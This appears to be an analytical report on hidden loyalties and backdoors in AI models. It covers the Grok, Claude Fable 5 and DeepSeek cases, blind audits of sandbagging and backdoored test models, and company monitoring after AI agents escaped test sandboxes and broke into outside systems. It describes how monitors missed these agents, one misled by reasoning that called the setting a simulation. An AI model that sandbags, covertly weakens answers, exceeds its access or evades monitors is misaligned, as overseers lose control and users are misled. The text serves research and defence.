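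He thought the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users see its prompts. That openness did make the instruction easy to find. But one employee had been able to add it without anyone's approval, and the company relied on users to notice.

Grok's other answers suggest that the favouritism was only in the prompt. Grok told some users that Musk "spreads lies", and when Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked it the question, it replied that he amplified disinformation.

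The second change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

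Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout ‘White Genocide’* quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody circumvented it, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person. It later posted the prompts on GitHub.

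Users noticed the change to Grok within hours because it brought up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. If Grok had made the same claims only when people asked about South Africa, the claims would have looked more like ordinary errors.

Grok also gave users an account of the instruction. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that this is unreliable evidence because language models often make things up. Grok's printout in February was accurate, but people could be sure of that only after Babuschkin confirmed it.

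It was also unclear which of Grok's statements the change had caused. After Grok questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the change. It had likewise been unclear whether the XZ backdoor caused the crashes on Gentoo.

### Grok's searches for Musk's views

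In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes searched the internet for Elon Musk's position before giving an opinion. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that this surprised some experts. Users of X had spotted the searches in Grok's displayed reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel".

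Willison first considered a hidden instruction, but the system prompt that Grok readily repeated did not mention Musk and told it to look for sources representing all sides. He then asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, and got a long comparison of the arguments. For another user, Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison guessed that when asked for its own opinion, Grok connected itself with xAI and xAI with Musk, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

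xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour unintended, but Willison had reached that view independently, and his change of wording supports it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the model as "systematically" consulting one person's views before answering some political questions. That is a bit strong, given how much the results varied.

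To fix the problem, xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) linked to the public record of the changes in a follow-up post, so anyone could check the new wording. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so whatever had inclined Grok to look up Musk's views was probably still there.

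The three Grok incidents show that people notice favouritism quickly when they can read the prompt or the reasoning, or when the answers are absurd. None of them shows a covert loyalty in Grok's weights. The first two came from written instructions, and in the third the model displayed its searches to the user.

### Limits that users of Claude Fable 5 could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a user asked for help developing the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without saying so. People learned of this from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic wrote there that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (original wording preserved in Willison, 2026).

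Anthropic introduced the limits to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After many researchers objected, it apologised and made the limits visible. Fable 5 now passes such requests to an older model and notifies the user.

Anthropic had disclosed these limits, though not where most users would look, so they were not a hidden loyalty. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement listed only the visible safeguards. For users, the effect was still similar to that of a hidden loyalty, since the model appeared to help while holding back for its maker's reasons. There is no public sign that anyone detected the limits from the answers, although users had only about a day to try.

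One reader of that essay expected a determined rival to work out the pattern within hours. Another doubted it, because a rival who had never seen the model's full-strength answers would not recognise a weakened one. The second argument seems stronger, since most users of Fable 5 had no unrestricted copy to compare with, as Codecov's customer had a trusted checksum. A third reader suggested that Anthropic had disclosed the limits partly because a whistleblower's revelation would have done its reputation far more harm. That is speculation, but the risk of a tip-off could plausibly discourage secrecy in this way.

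### DeepSeek's code and political terms

The hardest public case to interpret came from a deliberate test by the security company CrowdStrike, which asked several models to write code and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its location. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

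The researchers used 50 coding tasks and 121 combinations of details, and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model scored the answers. On a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The effect in R1 is probably real, although the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. R1 gave only 250 answers for each combination. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250, chance alone would produce a gap that large in three or four of 120 comparisons. But several related terms had the same effect, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. CrowdStrike also repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website about Uyghurs, and each one had severe security flaws. The flaws in websites for a football fan club were much less serious.

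The cause of the insecure code is unknown. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to assess why the model wrote it, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do so. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values might have led it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association might have affected its code. If so, DeepSeek intended the political training but not the security flaws.

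The pattern is also an odd way to serve the Chinese government. An industrial control system in Tibet would presumably belong to a Chinese company or public body, so weakening it would harm China's own infrastructure. Insecure code for Uyghur groups would be more useful to the government, but a general negative association with the names would explain both results.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. The case for intent is stronger here, because Chinese law openly requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse such requests because of that law, the refusals are closer to open bias than to a hidden loyalty.

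Some of the press coverage blurred this distinction. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* took CrowdStrike's numbers as a measure of how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". That is a reasonable reading of the refusals, but the numbers on insecure code do not show that the effect was designed. To settle whether it was, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and records of who chose it and why, which the public weights do not contain.

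### No public case in a deployed model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone planting a loyalty in the weights of a model in general use. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions only researchers' test models and one deployed model that tended to consult a particular person's views. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise gives only one deployed example, Grok 4, and leaves open whether anyone intended that behaviour.

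This is weak evidence that no such loyalty exists. Apart from the DeepSeek anomaly and Grok's off-topic replies, these incidents were discovered because people could read a prompt, a model's reasoning or a system card. A loyalty in the weights might not appear in any of them. Both papers also describe the threat as neglected, so probably few people have looked for one.

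## How often audits find aims planted in test models

There are too few public incidents to estimate how often model audits succeed, just as Juniper's one successful code review isn't enough to estimate how often such reviews fail. Researchers therefore plant an aim in a test model and have other people, or an AI agent, look for it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count the misses, and they can also count false alarms if they include harmless models.

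### The first blind audits

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of experiment for language models in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. The aim was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions, but that tools that analyse a model's internal calculations could recover the aim.

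Three out of four is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had given them harmless models designed to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, added such models in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models for another to audit. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities by doing worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless, but the first team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

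The auditors had up to 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, question them and examine their internal states. They judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and suspected all three harmless ones, largely because of their odd habits.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, and this exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for random guessing.

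Retraining seems more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since a developer could retrain every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging. It is less clear how retraining would help with the model that favours one road builder, because there may be no agreed correct rating to train it on.

Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate a success rate. Reading and questioning mostly worked in the practice game, where the models were simpler, but the auditors missed a sandbagging model there too.

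### AuditBench

Human auditors are slow and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, so they could repeat each audit 16 times. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

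The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
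| A second AI that sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A second AI that begins many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Reports on standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's text. Without the second AI, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue a text, it never did. The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

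The type of model mattered at least as much as the tool. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from sample conversations. The researchers had also trained all of them not to confess, some more thoroughly than others. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group and 22.2% of the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Any single audit success rate therefore depends as much on the test models as on the auditor.

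The agent often had the right evidence but misread it. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports on its test conversations described this, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. An internal tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

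The audits also found a fault that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts the researchers checked, the model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. They traced this to a mistake in their training data, corrected it, and reran the affected experiments. An auditor who found the same fault in a commercial model might well have suspected tampering.

*AuditBench* gives no false alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. The auditing agent also had to make ten guesses every time, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to report.

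### Scanners for model backdoors

A scanner looks for a narrower target than an open-ended audit does, usually a particular phrase that makes a model misbehave. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on the tendency of backdoored models to repeat the data used to plant the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain the procedure:

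1. The scanner gets the model to produce 510 samples of text, which often include fragments of its training data.
2. It collects phrases that keep recurring in these samples.
3. It puts each phrase in front of some ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the model concentrate on the phrase, largely ignore the question and give unusually predictable answers.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious phrases and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

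The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but from a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

Microsoft's researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, so other people's models would be a fairer test. They tried two recently published scanners on their models and found lower detection rates than those in the original papers. One scanner detected none of the six backdoored versions of a small Qwen model. Microsoft's scanner may similarly lose some accuracy when others try it.

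It also needs a way to measure misbehaviour. For the insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts known types of vulnerability. For the road-repair model, someone would have to devise a measure of unfair ratings, which is much harder.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a test for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data or a clean copy of the model. The auditors know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but not what triggers it. The test includes roughly 800 backdoored models, with between one billion and 70 billion weights.

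The method that did best simply tried about 24,000 short strings on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the real trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger could be sure of including it only by listing every possible one. Three more sophisticated search methods never found the real trigger. They tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

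The simple method also produced many false triggers. One model misbehaved in response to 97% of random strings, so the real trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. A further measurement, based on how the weights respond to each string, removed most of the false triggers. Hughes and colleagues still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest that a model is suspicious in itself if almost anything can jailbreak it. That is a reasonable warning sign, though careless training could also make a model this easy to jailbreak.

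Auditors may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* was designed to respond to various references to Joe Biden, but it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A newer method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), ranked phrases resembling the real trigger highest for one test model, although none of them set off the backdoor. Such phrases would give a human investigator a good lead but would not prove that the model had a backdoor.

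Auditors could also use simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that these classifiers can recognise inputs likely to activate a backdoor, even when built without examples of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these techniques depend on having prompts that activate the backdoor. Both points seem right, because researchers can build the classifier without knowing the trigger, but it can flag the backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, which may never happen during an audit.

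### Tests aimed at hidden loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports the most direct test so far. The researchers trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician in certain conversations. They tried five ways of exposing the loyalty from the models' outputs alone, and varied how much the auditor knew. They made 30 attempts for each combination of method and model.

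Auditors who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing. Telling them the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared did not help. When they knew the politician's name but not the circumstances, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the method and the model. After a person checked the results, none of these methods produced a false alarm on the untouched models.

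False alarms became a problem when the auditor knew both the name and the circumstances. With that information, an automated auditor brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations without the training, compared with 40% with it. Each version had only 20 conversations, so the difference could be partly chance. Still, an auditor who knows what to look for can apparently lead a model into loyal-looking answers even if it wasn't trained to give them.

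An auditor who already suspects a particular politician could confirm the suspicion by comparing names. When the researchers repeated one of the audits with four other politicians, the rate was 18% for the politician in the planted aim and 4% to 8% for the others. Without a suspect, the auditor would have to try every plausible name and circumstance. With 100 names, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that comes to 100,000 conversations. The researchers consider such a broad search too expensive. A large AI company could probably afford that many automated conversations, but the right name would have to be on the list, and some of the 5,000 pairs would look suspicious by chance.

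*ToxScreen* includes a similar case, in which models spoke badly of one famous person whenever that person came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest backdoor in their collection, because nobody can find it by trying strings unless they already suspect who the target is.

The results for one behaviour in *AuditBench* are more encouraging. Some of its models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When it had the models write the user's part of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent, which had not been told which company to ask about, then compared how the models treated staff of different AI companies. It identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the versions with the milder training against confessing.

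*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes how two AI safety organisations, Apart Research and Formation Research, also gave outside participants small models with a hidden loyalty. The participants did not know whom the models served. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still lists as an open question whether existing defences and tools for reading a model's internals can detect such loyalties.

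### Outputs, weights and training data

More access to a model doesn't always help an audit. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, but in *AuditBench*, tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by more than three points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw readings were too long and noisy for the agent to use directly. A human expert or a more capable agent might learn more from them.

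Access to the training data looks more promising, at least when the planted examples are easy to recognise. In the experiment with the politician, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rated how worrying they were. In the set where 12.5% of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. With about 3% planted, only one of the three highest-rated conversations was, but one real example is enough to start an investigation.

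In both samples the AI also gave two innocent conversations the highest rating. Two false alarms in 100 conversations are easy to check, but at the same rate a training set of a million conversations would produce about 20,000. An auditor could reduce the work by looking for patterns, such as the same name recurring among the flagged conversations.

Hughes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that auditors have the training data, because the culprit might have deleted it and outsiders who examine an open model usually never had it. Deleted training data would at least be an anomaly to a company auditing its own model.

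### What a flagged model means

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a hidden loyalty. An audit catches 80% of the disloyal models and wrongly flags 5% of the loyal ones. These numbers are invented, and few of the audits described above did as well. Out of 100,000 models, the audit would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disloyal | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Loyal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
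| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged models are disloyal, so the probability that a flagged model is disloyal is

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%.

A company shouldn't withdraw a model or accuse an employee because of a flag alone, but it shouldn't ignore the flag, which raises the probability of disloyalty about 16-fold. If a model passes the audit, that probability falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700.

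A company could audit a flagged model again. If repeat audits had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, a model flagged twice would have a 20% chance of being disloyal, and one flagged three times would have an 80% chance. But only about half of disloyal models would be flagged all three times, so a company that required three flags before acting would miss the other half.

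Mistakes in different audits are often related. In the sandbagging game, the harmless models' odd habits misled the people who read the answers and caused false alarms in the tools that examined the models' internal states. A second audit is therefore more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the training data or the records of who changed what.

The result also depends heavily on the initial probability. If a credible tip-off had raised the chance of disloyalty to 10%, a flag from the same audit would raise it to 64%. An audit that is nearly useless for screening every model can therefore be quite informative about a model that people have reason to suspect.

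### How far the results carry over

Someone auditing a commercial model would not know whether there was anything to find, and would have to decide when to stop looking. The agent in *AuditBench* was confident that a hidden behaviour existed, so it could keep looking until it ran out of time. The auditors in the sandbagging game were in a more realistic position, and they did much worse.

The test models may also be easier to audit than a model with a real hidden loyalty. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues say this may leave clearer signs inside a model than a behaviour that develops more gradually. An insider at an AI company might also have more time and skill to plant a loyalty than a research team that needs dozens of test models. *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game both used Llama 3.3, so their results may partly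 reflect the peculiarities of that model.

The US government's experience suggests that detection methods don't carry over easily from one kind of model to another. From 2020, its intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, found that a technique which worked on image recognition often failed on language. Statistical checks of the weights were fast and worked best on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. The report describes finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

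The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without anyone planting them. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Someone could exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted one, and Reese and colleagues write that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Even a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. An auditor would need evidence from outside the model, as with deniable backdoors in ordinary software.

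Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors in some machine learning models. This rules out an efficient scanner that detects every backdoor in every model, though a hidden loyalty in a language model could still be detectable.

The best success rate in *AuditBench*, 58%, may understate what an AI auditor could achieve on the same test models today. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and much more capable models are now available. Many of the agent's failures came from using its tools poorly and drawing wrong conclusions from good evidence, which a better model could plausibly avoid.

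## Monitoring AI systems without relying on luck

An audit examines a model after someone may have tampered with it. A company that builds its own models can also monitor them during training and use, and decide in advance who will investigate anything odd. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how well AI companies currently do this. In both, models broke into other organisations' computers while trying to solve cybersecurity tests. Nobody had planted a loyalty in these models, so the incidents are evidence about monitoring in general.

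### How OpenAI and Anthropic noticed the break-ins

OpenAI ran its tests on computers that should have had no internet access. In July its AI agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report describe what staff had noticed by then.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
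|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how important the messages were |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the store | They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
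| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving login credentials | Investigators connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were online again by 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives AI tools much of the credit. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separated significant signals from routine activity in the company's security data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

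On 27 June, the responders traced the alert to its true cause but saw no need to stop the test, because its whole purpose was hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI understood what was going on about eight weeks after the first observation.

Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in tests built by an outside partner. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

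A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while staff were collecting transcripts, the records of what the models had written and done, for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that its first search had relied on an AI agent, which had missed a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

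Anthropic's routine monitoring had therefore missed all four, one of them for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a likely reason: the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. Reviewing all of them would help less with a hidden loyalty, because a model that overrates one firm's bids leaves nothing as distinctive as a web address to search for.

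### Records of every change

Approval records exposed the planted Linux change. An AI company can keep similar records and require a second person to approve each change to its training data, training code and system prompts before it takes effect. It can also make the records tamper-evident by including in each entry a checksum of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who checks the chain can see where it breaks. If someone outside the team keeps a copy of the latest checksum, nobody can replace the whole chain unnoticed.

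Requiring a second person to approve changes would probably have stopped the instruction that a single employee gave Grok in February 2025. This is the safeguard most directly relevant to hidden loyalties, because planting one requires changing the data, code or instructions somewhere. But a record of who approved a dataset doesn't show what it will teach the model. XZ's public history recorded who had added the hostile files, and that record alone didn't alert anyone.

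Companies do not always know what they are training their models on. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, and by spring 2026 its teams were producing these tasks faster than anyone could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. As far as Anthropic has said, these problems were all mistakes, but a deliberate change might have gone unnoticed among them.

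The freeze also gives an idea of the effort involved. In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. A small developer could not do that, although it would also have fewer changes to check. Anthropic's regulatory proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have leading developers protect their weights and training systems against threats from inside the company as well as outside.

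### Earlier versions for comparison

Ericsson could date the Athens taps because it had old copies of the exchanges' memory. A developer can similarly save copies of a model during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It went back to a copy from three days earlier, before the model picked up the habit, changed the tasks and resumed training. OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as training went on. Once investigators know when a behaviour began, they can look at what went into the training just before.

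Comparing versions would also help with the model that secretly favours one road builder. If the model favours the firm because of its good reputation, both versions should do so, whereas a preference planted between the two versions would appear only in the later one. Suppose the earlier version picks the firm in 50% of evenly matched comparisons and the later one in 55%. A tester would need about 1,560 comparisons with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer can run those quickly, but the tester still has to include the right firm. Ordinary training also shifts many preferences a little, so a small difference may not have been planted. If the loyalty was already in the oldest copy, comparing versions won't reveal it.

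Storing old copies of a model is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Security is a bigger concern, because a thief could steal an old copy as well as the current one.

### Alerts that someone has to answer

After the July break-ins, OpenAI introduced a new rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so the rule would have stopped the test if the alert had been classed as that severe. OpenAI is also working out which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run.

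The usual objection to adding alerts is alarm fatigue: people who see many false alarms tend to dismiss real ones. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some faulty training tasks that monitors had correctly flagged. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss. It also turns off its cybersecurity filters during hacking tests because they would trigger very often. In each of the first three incidents, they would have flagged more than 40% of the model's turns.

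People could not read every transcript themselves. At two minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's first scan would have taken more than 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year. Companies can have AI do the first reading and reserve human review for events that should never happen, such as an unapproved change to the training data. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which set off an alarm when something accesses a resource that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

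A bad explanation can also mislead an AI monitor, as one misled Fedora's developers about XZ. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In another incident, the reasoning helped detection, because the monitor responded only to the model's own remarks about the harm it had done. It therefore seems sensible to monitor a model both with and without its reasoning.

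### Testing the monitors

Replaying old incidents to test a monitor takes little effort, but there are few to replay and the results vary a lot. Another of Anthropic's monitors would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one incident, 55% in the second and 7% in the third. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so the test was probably too easy.

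The company could measure its monitoring better by planting harmless test cases without telling the staff on duty. It might make an unapproved change to the training data, or add a model with a known mild preference to those awaiting an audit, and count how many of these its staff catch. The experiments on test models tested outside auditors and AI agents this way. The company would be testing its own routine, including whether anyone follows up an alert.

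Catching all of 20 planted cases would not prove much, because a team that missed 14% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. But planted cases also help against alarm fatigue, because a reviewer who has seen 1,000 false alarms and no real one has little reason to read the next one carefully. The company has to keep a protected list of the cases and remove them afterwards, and the results apply only to the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of. Anthropic's audits before release did not predict its models' break-ins. Anthropic had never tried a hacking test that had no proper solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

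### Evaluators from outside

Monitoring isn't much use if the culprit runs it. Eddie Tipton was his employer's head of information security, and Freund would normally have reported the XZ backdoor to Jia Tan. Separating training from oversight helps against one dishonest employee, because the people who train a model then cannot edit the records or choose its reviewers. The monitoring system also needs protection. Axios reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems could read credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

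If a company's leaders ordered the loyalty themselves, someone outside the company would have to find it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

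Access to the training process matters a great deal for finding hidden loyalties, because tests of a finished model miss so many. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews, but a dishonest company could choose what to supply. For the 2026 break-ins, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, and Anthropic permits them to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, which may be enough to investigate known incidents but not to uncover a slow, patient effort. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before adding the backdoor.

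Wider access could make it easier to steal a model's weights. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's computers and never taking a copy of the weights. Anthropic has also cut the number of accounts with standing access to its weights. Each evaluator is still another potential insider threat, so the case for access is strongest when the team is small.

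Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, which Juniper gave as a reason for withholding details from Congress. A confidentiality agreement addresses most of this concern, since the evaluators can read everything and publish only their conclusions. But the public then has to trust the evaluators, and a company might pick lenient ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposal therefore requires evaluators with no financial ties to the company and a system for assigning them.

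A more basic problem with a proposal from OpenAI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), is that most of the measurement methods and assessor institutions it depends on do not exist yet. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money may not be the main obstacle. It is harder to ensure that assessors are skilled, as the accredited laboratory's mistake with Juniper's firewalls shows.

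### Reports from colleagues and other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within three days, which is strong evidence that sharing findings helps. But OpenAI was disclosing a confirmed break-in, whereas the three organisations that noticed something odd about Orion had only suspicions. Sharing suspicions would matter more for finding a hidden loyalty. If eighty cities used the same road-repair model, they could pool their results and detect in one year a slight preference that would take one city almost 80 years to detect, provided that the favoured firm bid in all of them.

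A central office that collected such suspicions would receive many worthless ones, as Mandia conceded about his own proposal. Companies also have legal reasons to stay quiet. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident. Keeping reports confidential would reduce publicity, but a company would probably still want protection from having its report used against it in court.

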